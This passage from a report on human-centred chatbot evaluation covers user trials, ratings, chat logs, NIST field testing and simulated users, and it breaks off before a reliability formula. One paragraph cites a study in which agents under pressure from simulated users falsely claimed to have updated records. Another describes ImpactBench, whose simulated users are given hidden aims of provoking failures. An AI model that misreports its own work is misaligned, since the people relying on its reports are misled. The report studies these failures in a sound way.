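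If the health service cares about the product, it can test the product and accept that an update may arrive halfway through. The researchers should then randomly assign people to every group each week, so that an update affects all the groups using the product at the same time. If they tested one layout in March and another in April, they couldn't separate the effect of the layout from that of the update. They should also record the date of every conversation and check whether results changed on the day of a known release.

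### Why accuracy is not enough

In the third stage, researchers choose measures. For the warfarin study, the obvious one is the share of people who choose a suitable painkiller. Researchers also need to count dangerous choices separately, to distinguish taking ibuprofen from smaller mistakes such as taking nothing for a mild headache.

Some harms, which researchers call interaction harms, don't appear in an accuracy score because they arise from the interaction and not from any particular reply. They include emotional dependence on a chatbot, manipulation of a user's beliefs or choices, and overreliance, which means accepting a chatbot's answers when they are wrong. Each message in a long exchange might pass a safety test while the exchange as a whole changes how someone thinks or lives. A model-only test can also overstate the harm from a model's falsehoods, because users may notice and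 reject them.

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the advice. In a worked example, *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* proposes a study of hiring managers who use a chatbot to judge applicants. One of its measures is the weight of advice, usually defined as

(final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment).

If a manager first gives an applicant 40 out of 100, the chatbot suggests 80 and the manager settles on 70, the weight is 0.75, because the manager moved 30 of the 40 points towards the chatbot's suggestion. A high weight is good when the chatbot is right but harmful when it is wrong, so the proposal is to compare the two cases. It also includes checking whether the chatbot's influence differs with the applicant's gender or another protected attribute. A drawback of the measure is that people who must commit to a first judgment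 may think harder than those who ask the chatbot straight away.

Dependence develops more slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants could discuss anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

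Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). In the revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the assigned format nor the assigned kind of conversation significantly affected any of the four. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of them.

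The trial can't show that heavy use made people lonelier, because the researchers randomly assigned the format and topic but let participants decide how long to talk. A break-up in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to spend more time with the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this can't account for events during the month. A trial of heavy use would have to assign the amount of use, for instance by encouraging half of the participants to talk for 20 minutes a day and the other half for five.

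The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after adjustment for how long they used the chatbot each day. But the format affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Someone who spent six minutes a day typing was therefore a keener user than most in the text group, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was about average for that group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal time makes text look worse even when the format has no effect. The main analysis of a randomised trial should therefore compare the groups as assigned, without adjusting for anything the assignment could have changed.

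The lack of a significant effect is also limited evidence of safety. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had used it for a week. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT in any format made people more or less lonely than they would have been without it.

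### Can ratings replace outcomes?

It is very easy to ask people how useful a chatbot was, and companies already collect such ratings. But participants in HALIE and the Oxford trial thought well of models that had barely helped them. Morabito and colleagues tested one possible reason, that people judge a model against what they have heard about it.

In one study, each of 162 participants used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. They first read a page that described their model either accurately or as a better or worse model than it was. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. The researchers measured participants' opinions before and after, and GPT-5 scored the finished work.

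People who had read an exaggerated description of the model began with higher opinions of it than those who had read an understated one, rating its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 compared with 4.79. After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it. Changes in people's opinions were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it, but not significantly to the quality of their work.

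The study gives good reason to distrust comparisons of ratings between models with different reputations. It is less conclusive about whether quality affects ratings. The researchers compared quality with the change in people's opinions, not with their final ratings, so better results might still go with higher final ratings. The quality scores were also noisy, which makes real relationships harder to detect. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with people's, about the same as people's scores had with each other. Each person reported both their expectations and their opinions in questionnaires, which tends to make the two look more closely related than they are.

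*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey with 388 responses, gathered mostly through technology forums. It found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. This could be due to habit, or it could be that people who like their first chatbot have less reason to try another.

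Ratings are the right measure of users' experience, such as whether patients found the chatbot confusing or would use it again. Researchers can make them fairer by hiding the model's name and asking what people expected beforehand. In the warfarin study, ratings would usefully add to the record of what patients chose, but couldn't replace it.

### Can conversation logs replace a study?

Searching conversations for complaints can miss most of a chatbot's failures, because users often give no sign that anything is wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they typed. They classified 63% as containing a failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. The failure was visible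 in another 12%, and the rest were mixed.

The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. Nearly two-thirds consisted of a single user message, and someone who sends only one message has no chance to complain about the reply. In longer conversations, 50% of failures still came without a signal, so the absence of a signal is weak evidence of success.

Language models did the classifying, which adds another uncertainty. Three of them first tagged each conversation with signals such as frustration or an ignored correction, and Claude Opus 4.6 then decided from a list of these tags whether there had been a failure. It agreed with GPT-5.4 in 94% of cases when both used the lists, and in 86% when both read the conversations. The two models may agree and both be wrong about what the user wanted. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", the user ends the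 conversation abruptly and without explanation, but satisfied users also leave without comment.

Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to see whether they fail in the same way. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies, so the fall in the failure rate is more informative.

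Chat logs show what people ask and how they phrase it, and they cover rare situations that researchers would not think to include in a study. But they don't show what users decide to do afterwards. If a woman with a headache reads two lines of the reply and closes the app, her log looks the same whether she then takes paracetamol or ibuprofen. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users a few days later what they did, although some would not reply and others would misremember.

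### Cost, speed and ethics

Studies with people cost more than benchmarks, but a simple one need not be expensive. Morabito and colleagues paid $12.50 an hour. At that rate, paying the 470 people in the example above for half an hour each would cost about $3,000, and paying 981 people for five minutes a day over four weeks would cost about $29,000. Recruitment fees, software and staff time are extra, and studies that need doctors, patients or expert markers cost far more.

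The expense is therefore a good reason not to run such a study for every minor update, but a weak reason to skip it entirely before a health service adopts a chatbot. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* recommends reducing the cost with shared protocols, standard tasks and common software, such as CheckMate, a prototype platform that records people's conversations with models. Simulated users may be even cheaper for early rounds, if they behave enough like real ones.

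Speed is a harder problem. The Oxford trial appeared in a journal 16 months after data collection ended, when its models were already out of date. Posting results early shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Keeping a study running is a more thorough solution. Researchers reuse the same tasks, marking rules and recruitment process, and add each important new model as another group. They also keep recruiting for the comparison group, because the other sources people use change too. The second round then needs little more than participants and markers.

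Some findings also last longer than others. A joint score of 70% may be out of date within months, but the finding that 40 patients in 100 don't mention warfarin would remain useful until patients' habits or the chatbot's questions changed, because it concerns people as much as models.

Realistic tests raise an ethical concern because they may expose people to bad advice. Assigned scenarios avoid most of this danger because nobody acts on the answer. With real patients, the health service could record each person's choice and have a pharmacist correct any unsafe one before the patient takes anything. Researchers would still observe the mistake. Excluding the most vulnerable people also protects them, but then researchers can't learn how the chatbot affects those it could harm most. For harms that researchers can't ethically provoke, such as severe dependence, *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*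 suggests using records of past conversations instead.

Deceiving participants needs its own justification. Morabito and colleagues misled two-thirds of their participants about which model they were using. The researchers had approval from an ethics board, judged the risk to be minimal, and revealed the deception at the end.

### Testing in the field

Controlled studies are usually too small to detect rare harms. If none of 300 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of participants. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people. This is one reason to add a later stage in which people use the chatbot in ordinary life. The health service could offer it first to a randomly chosen half of its clinics and compare hospital admissions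 for bleeding. Such a trial would measure the effects of what patients actually do, but it would be slow, and researchers would learn little about why a patient chose badly unless they also had the conversations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has included field testing in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing confirms what an application can do, red teaming has people deliberately try to make it misbehave, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. According to NIST, five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

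Field testers first chatted about a subject of their choice. They then asked about a television series while trying to avoid spoilers, planned a meal and a trip. The instructions gave the topic, but testers supplied their own tastes and dietary restrictions and could send as many messages as they liked. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 means the highest risk of invalid or unreliable output.

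| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task. Within each row, results varied widely with the level of testing. Application C looked worst with fixed prompts and best with field testers, while application B looked worst with field testers. The fixed prompts for meal planning may have been harder than what people asked. In those prompts, the same hamburgers and hot dogs had to suit a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease, and one prompt included a request for them "the more raw, the better".

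The field scores also combine judgments from annotators and testers, who did not always agree. Trained annotators who read the conversations rated the risk of application C at 3.56, while the testers rated it at 2.03 in their questionnaires. For application B, the testers rated the risk higher, at 5.00 compared with the annotators' 3.58.

The pilot's field testing resembled a controlled study with realistic tasks more than a trial in everyday life. NIST accessed the applications through APIs, the testers knew they were testing, and they reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, not whether they did.

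No results from a later round seem to have appeared, and NIST's recent work on ARIA has focused on helping others run such tests. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described the programme as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems. In May, NIST announced that a group in its AI Consortium would help develop a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, and an evaluation planning manual followed on 18 September. A separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), describes a four-stage method for building customised assessments of real-world impact. It was open for public comment until 6 October.

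## Can simulated users replace real ones?

To save time and money, many evaluators have a second language model play the user. This method can produce thousands of conversations overnight. Researchers have tested how well these simulated users predict real people's results on medical scenarios, exam questions and customer service tasks.

### How a simulated user works

The evaluator first writes instructions for the simulator, the model that will play the user. In the warfarin example, the evaluator might describe a 67-year-old who takes warfarin, has ibuprofen at home and wants to know what to take for a headache. The simulator writes an opening message, and software passes it to the chatbot. The chatbot's reply goes back to the simulator, which writes the next message, and so on.

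A simulator's instructions can contain too little detail or too much. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators couldn't steer a simulator that had no goal, and that a simulator given every detail just repeated the details, so it used a short summary of what the user wants. A summary isn't enough when the right answer depends on a particular fact, such as the warfarin. The evaluator then has to supply the fact and hope that the simulator mentions it, or forgets to, as a patient would.

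The conversation also needs a stopping rule. It can end when the simulator gives a final answer or produces an end marker, or when it reaches a maximum number of messages set by the evaluator. Naous and colleagues note that models trained as assistants rarely end a conversation when they play the user. A simulator that keeps asking questions gives the chatbot more chances to get things right than a person who leaves after one reply.

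Finally, the evaluator scores the result. Some evaluators compare the simulated user's final decision with an answer key, which is the closest equivalent to a joint score. Others check what the chatbot did, such as whether it changed the right order in a shop's database, or use a third model to judge its behaviour.

### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. They prompted it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages reasonably short and not invent symptoms. It received a scenario and the same two questions as the human participants, and talked to one of the three chatbots until it had answered both. The researchers ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each chatbot, producing 300 conversations.

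The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The human participants did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases. On the course of action, the simulated patients scored almost the same as the models alone (56.3%), so the simulation added little to testing the models without users. On naming conditions, the models alone scored 94.9%, and the simulation reproduced only about half of the drop from that score to the human participants' score.

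The simulated patients also varied too little to stand in for different people. Each group of ten was one model run ten times with the same prompt, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

To see whether simulated patients at least struggled with the same scenarios as people, the researchers fitted a straight line to the simulated and human scores. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too, while 0 would mean no linear relationship between the two sets of scores. The table shows the coefficients with their 95% margins of error.

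| Chatbot | Choosing what to do | Naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The coefficients in the first column are low partly because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%. If people's scores ranged only from 25% to 60%, the coefficient could not exceed 0.35 even if the simulation perfectly separated the easy scenarios from the hard ones. The simulated patients may therefore have predicted which scenarios were hard somewhat better than these coefficients suggest. The same effect can't explain why the second column shows no sign of a positive relationship, although ten scenarios per chatbot are too few to rule one out.

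### Training a simulator on real conversations

Chang and colleagues had thousands of real conversations from ChatBench, so they could train a simulator as well as test one. Their simulator, based on GPT-4o, reads an exam question and writes a first message to the chatbot. After each reply, it writes another message or, if the conversation has answered the question, ends with "Answer:" and a letter.

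The researchers trained it on conversations about 237 of the questions, using each participant message and final answer as an example to imitate. They then had it hold ten new conversations about each of the other 159 questions. The table shows how well different methods predicted people's accuracy on those 159 questions, excluding any with fewer than five human answers. The average error is in percentage points.

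| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 | 40 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| Earlier simulator (IQA-EVAL) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 18 | 22 |
| Two-step simulator, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Two-step simulator, trained | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

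Training the simulator on real conversations clearly helped, but the untrained simulator had a lower correlation with people's results than a free-text test with no user. For Llama, the free-text test reached a correlation of 0.61, and the trained simulator's was only 0.04 higher. The gain over the free-text test was larger for GPT-4o.

The test was also fairly easy for the trained simulator. The new questions covered the same five subjects as its training data, and it talked to the same two chatbots. Because the researchers split the data by question, many participants probably contributed conversations to both the training and test data. Evaluators usually want to predict how people will do with a new chatbot, which this experiment didn't test.

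### Why simulated users do too well

A simulated patient usually runs on the same kind of model as the chatbot, so it has medical knowledge that most patients lack. Telling it to act as if it knew no medicine doesn't remove that knowledge. If the model recognises gallstones in the scenario, it will probably mention where the pain is, a detail that one of the Oxford participants left out.

Simulators also write more complete and cooperative messages than people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. The people played the same customer roles as the simulators in the same 165 tasks.

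About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote when simulating users. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o replied in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the human one. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain than simulators, which often apologised or suggested an alternative.

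These habits probably come from training models to be helpful assistants. Naous and colleagues found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users, and that a simulator trained from a model without assistant training predicted real users' messages better. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 read real conversations and wrote the user's next message. A model judge scored how closely each message resembled a user's, giving the real messages 4.07 out of 5 and GPT-5's 2.94.

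Simulators also fail to copy people's mistakes. Before training, Chang and colleagues' simulator got far more questions right every time than real users did. A simulator also processes the chatbot's entire reply, unlike the woman in the headache example. An evaluator could give the simulator only the beginning of some replies, but would first need to know how far people usually read.

### How far off are the success rates?

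On τ-bench, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human users, according to the benchmark's automatic marking. The rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators (up to 77.8%) and lower with all four models specially trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty in following complicated roles, not to greater realism. One of the four sometimes began the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

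The human figure also has problems. Participants were acting as customers, and a GPT-5 program removed conversations in which they seemed to play the role badly. In a trial, the program rejected 6 of 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to remove conversations with terse or careless customers, the remaining ones may have been easier for the agent than real conversations.

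The participants also often disagreed with the automatic marking. They considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Customers can be wrong about whether an agent has changed their order correctly, so this doesn't show which judgment is better. But if the benchmark's scoring is at fault, a more realistic simulator won't fix it.

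An average can hide errors in opposite directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks so that success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 45% of conversations with US participants, only five points below the simulated average. But it succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

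Part of the first difference is due to how the researchers selected the tasks. They put a task in the hardest group if the agent failed all five simulated runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five about a third of the time. The second difference is harder to explain this way. The average success rate across all the shopping tasks was about 68%, so if the tasks selected at 60% were simulated again, their success rate would be more likely to rise than fall.

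An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user, so a developer could raise it without changing the agent. With the same agent on all 115 shopping tasks, the success rate was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

A simulator can also be a better substitute for some people than for others. The agent succeeded on 51% of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%. The gap between simulated and human success rates, averaged across difficulty levels, was 12 points for the Standard American English group and 20 for the African American Vernacular English group. An evaluator who used only the simulator would have missed the difference between the groups.

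### Making simulators behave more like people

The simplest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave less like an assistant. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

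Another approach is to train a model on what users write. Naous and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and when the user would end the conversation. The opening messages of this model, UserLM-8b, varied about as much as those of real users. When UserLM-8b played the user in coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user.

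The lower figure is more accurate only if people would also succeed about 57% of the time, and comparing two simulators can't show that. UserLM-8b did poorly in the comparison with people on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, ordinary GPT-4o scored 71.2, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0.

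Its successor, UserLM-2.0, still falls well short of real conversations. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), 71.8% of its conversations passed a test of naturalness, but only 46.2% met the overall standard for validity, which also requires the simulator to stick to its task. That was still 1.66 times the next-best simulator's share. Training can also improve how simulators rate chatbots. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators' ratings matched people's more closely than prompted simulators' ratings did across 909 tutoring and writing conversations.

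A third approach gives the simulator a range of difficult personalities. Chopra and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), started with a program that generated instructions for simulating terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague customers. A language model repeatedly revised the program, keeping versions whose simulated customers resembled real ones and covered more of their variety. The final personas included a distracted commuter and a forgetful older person, with instructions such as leaving the order number out of the first message.

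Sixteen people read conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the new simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, about the same as real people (80.0%) and far more often than the original simulator (46.5%). The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with the new simulated customers and another only on conversations with the original simulator. In 239 live chats with people, the first agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the second 29.5%. If each agent had about half of the chats, this difference could be due to chance.

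These results are encouraging, but a simulator that passes for human may still predict real users' results badly. The main experiments didn't test whether an agent succeeds as often with the new simulated customers as it does with people. Likewise, *PersonaEval* (2026), which uses personas to test surveys, chatbots and websites, leaves a rigorous comparison with real users to future work.

### What ImpactBench measures

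*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users on a much larger scale. Claude Sonnet 5 plays every user, either a teenager or an adult, for up to six turns. Its instructions specify a persona, a goal, a hidden aim of provoking a failure, and moves to make at certain turns. It words each message in response to the chatbot's last reply rather than following a fixed script.

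In one example, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course. At the third turn, the learner might mention that the enrolment deadline is close, to pressure the chatbot to decide. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judges whether the chatbot invited the learner to weigh the options. The benchmark has 809 such criteria, covering areas such as health, learning, privacy and relationships.

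Across 48,540 conversations, ten chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests that looked for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others. These figures measure how chatbots behave under pressure, so we can't conclude from them that nearly half of users come to harm, or even that chatbots show the harmful behaviour in nearly half of ordinary conversations.

Experts rated 81% of a sample of simulated users at least somewhat realistic, and a majority of the expert raters agreed with the model judge in 83% of the cases they checked. This supports using the benchmark to find undesirable behaviour. Researchers need to study real people, as the four-week ChatGPT trial did, to learn whether that behaviour leaves them worse at making decisions or more dependent on a chatbot.

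### Where simulated users are useful

Even an atypical simulated user can reveal a fault. If a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a simulated user who has mentioned taking warfarin, its developer should fix the problem before any patient encounters it. These tests are most convincing when the evaluator can check the failure directly. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), a paper from the company ProofAgent.ai, reports that agents under pressure from simulated users claimed to have updated records when the log showed they had not. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often real users will encounter it.

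Simulated users are good for stress tests because an evaluator can make thousands of them impatient, confused or manipulative without upsetting anyone or waiting for rare cases to occur.

Simulators can also help compare two versions of a chatbot, if they make about the same error with both. This is plausible when the new version differs only in having better medical knowledge, but less so when it asks more questions. A simulator will usually answer all of them, which most people in one round of the Wayfinding AI interviews did not, so the simulation would exaggerate the benefit of asking.

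### Checking a simulator against people

Before relying on a simulated score, evaluators should have people do some of the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard ones. Evaluators can then report whether people's results rank the chatbots in the same order as the simulated results. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they need to test it on different human conversations.

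Researchers should compare simulated and real users on their final decisions as well as their style, and do so separately for different groups of users. They should also check whether the simulator stops where a person would. In a pilot for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine people helped check this by reading simulated conversations while imagining that they had asked the original question.

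Evaluators can also use the human results to correct the simulated ones. Suppose people do a random sample of the tasks and simulated users do all of them. An estimate of the joint score on all the tasks is

J ≈ H + b(S − Sₕ).

H is people's average score on the sample, Sₕ is the simulated users' average on the same sample, and S is the simulated users' average on all the tasks. The number b is how much people's scores tend to rise for each point simulated scores rise. If people score 50% on the sample, while simulated users score 70% on the sample and 66% overall, the sample was slightly too easy. With b = 0.5, the estimate is 48%. The simulated users score 20 points too high on the sample, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between their two averages.

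The benefit depends on the correlation r between simulated and human scores across tasks. If simulated users do many more tasks than people, the correction reduces the number of human-tested tasks needed for a given precision by a fraction of about r². At ChatBench's correlations for GPT-4o, an untrained simulator would cut that number by about 17% and a trained one by about 40%. For Llama, the trained simulator would cut it by 42%, but using the free-text model-only score in the same formula would cut it by 37% without simulating anyone. Evaluators should therefore make this comparison before they pay to build a simulator.

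A successful check of a simulator against real users applies only to the chatbot, tasks and users in that study. People may adapt their prompts to a better model, as they did in the image-generation experiments, but a simulator trained on WildChat reflects only how people wrote to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Evaluators therefore need new results from real users when the chatbot or its users change substantially.

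## How should prompt quality and interface design enter a reliability figure?

A chatbot might lead 95% of the people who write complete prompts to the right result, but only about 75% of all its users. A report could give either number as the chatbot's reliability. The choice depends partly on who is responsible for a poor prompt and partly on what the reader wants to know.

### Is a poor prompt the user's mistake?

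Evaluators shouldn't mark a chatbot down because a user left out the one fact that mattered, just as nobody counts a breakdown against a petrol car if the driver filled it with diesel. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist who discussed the Oxford trial with VentureBeat, said that language models need prompts written with "a particular degree of quality" if people expect good output.

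Testing with good prompts also has practical advantages. Every model gets the same questions, so a difference in scores can't come from a difference in users. A developer can't raise the score by recruiting unusually skilled participants. People also improve with practice, so a test based on beginners' prompts could underrate a tool that most beginners will soon use better.

But the woman with the headache can't write a good prompt unless she already knows that warfarin matters, and if she knew that, she might not need the chatbot. Volkheimer doesn't think companies should hold users responsible either. She said that when customers don't do what a company wants, "the last thing you do is blame the customer", and that the company should first find out why.

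### What a model knows and what it does

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines. A system can fail because it lacks an ability or because something superficial stops it from showing the ability, and researchers should remove the superficial obstacles before deciding which.

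Babies seem to know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. So babies may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

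There is a good case for using complete prompts to measure a model's medical knowledge, since vague prompts can hide that knowledge. A model that recommends ibuprofen to someone who didn't mention taking warfarin might have warned against combining the two if the prompt had included the warfarin.

A model's knowledge is a poor reason to call its score on complete prompts reliability, because users depend on its performance. Noticing that a fact is missing and asking for it is also an ability, which complete prompts don't test. For example, the models tested by Hua and colleagues knew that skipping insulin was dangerous, but their questions seldom revealed that the patient had diabetes.

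The distinction also applies to users. The woman knows that she takes warfarin but didn't mention it in her message. If the app had asked "What other medicines do you take?", she could have answered correctly, so it would be a mistake to treat the omission as her failure.

Firestone also recommends giving people and machines the same constraints before comparing them. A chatbot that fails on a seven-word message should therefore be compared with a pharmacist who receives the same seven words by text, rather than one who can see the customer and ask questions.

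### Foreseeable use as part of the product

Diesel nozzles are too wide for the filler necks of most petrol cars. Engineers knew drivers would sometimes pick up the wrong nozzle, so they made the mistake harder to commit. The US rules for medical devices follow the same principle. The FDA has stated that when a manufacturer attributes a death to user error, the error still counts as a "nonconformity", or failure to meet requirements, because the manufacturer should have considered human factors during design.

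FDA's human factors guidance ranks the remedies for use errors, following an international standard. The preferred remedy is to design the hazard out, for example with a connector that fits only the right component. Protective measures such as alerts rank second. Training and warnings in the manual rank last, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual at hand.

A developer could design the hazard out of the headache chatbot by having it ask about other medicines before it names any painkiller. A protective measure could be a warning about blood thinners placed above any mention of ibuprofen. A page of tips on writing better prompts would be the least preferred remedy, but a developer who tests only with good prompts is in effect relying on those tips.

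FDA's guidance does not hold manufacturers responsible for "abnormal use", which the 2016 text described as intentional and reckless, violative or amounting to sabotage. According to Research Collective, a human factors firm, the revision of August 2026 defines it as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably control further through the interface. Forgetting to mention warfarin is not abnormal use. Hiding heavy drinking out of embarrassment is harder to classify, because the omission is deliberate but also foreseeable, and a chatbot that explained why it was asking might get an honest answer. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the revision left FDA's main expectations unchanged, including the preference for reducing risk through design.

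The comparison with medical devices is limited. An infusion pump has a definite list of tasks, so its maker can work out most of the ways people might misuse it, but people ask a general chatbot about almost anything. The evaluator therefore has to choose a task before asking which uses of the chatbot are foreseeable.

The other limit is that FDA doesn't ask for a reliability figure. It considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine and gives more weight to how serious the harm could be. Manufacturers have to show that better design could not remove any of the serious errors that remain. A chatbot with a joint score of 99% could fail that standard if the remaining 1% included a fatal mistake that a simple question would have prevented.

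### Which figure suits which purpose

Publishing a score for good prompts alongside a score for typical users avoids having to decide who is to blame for failures. Readers can also see how far the score drops for typical users. However, advertisers may quote the higher score and critics the lower one. Labels help, but a reader making one decision still has to know which score to use.

To measure what a model could do for skilled users, evaluators should use strong elicitation, with expert prompts and repeated attempts. This matters most for dangerous abilities. If novices fail to get useful help with a cyberattack because they ask bad questions, an experienced attacker might still get it from the same model. A law firm that plans to train its staff thoroughly might also want to know what skilled users can achieve.

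Evidence for a claim about consumers should come from typical consumers. If a company advertises that its chatbot helps people choose safe medicines, it should test the chatbot with people like its customers, who write their own prompts in the app it sells.

Model-only tests are enough for some purposes. A developer checking whether an update damaged the model's knowledge of drug interactions can run the same thousand questions before and after it. When users and the chatbot score poorly together, testing the model with complete prompts can show whether it lacks the knowledge or didn't receive the facts. The developer may also need to try a different test format, since rules about how the model must answer can create or hide failures.

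Model-only tests also suit systems that work with little human input. If pharmacy software sends every prescription to a model in the same complete form, the test doesn't need to account for poor prompts. It must still include the software around the model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network's best-practice document for automated evaluations, does not cover tests of AI agents because they raise further questions, such as how to design the surrounding software. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow it carefully and still not know what a score predicts about users.

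### Calculating reliability in use

Evaluators can combine prompt quality and interface design in a single calculation. They sort users' opening prompts into kinds, measure how often each kind leads to an acceptable result, and weight each success rate by how common that kind of prompt is:

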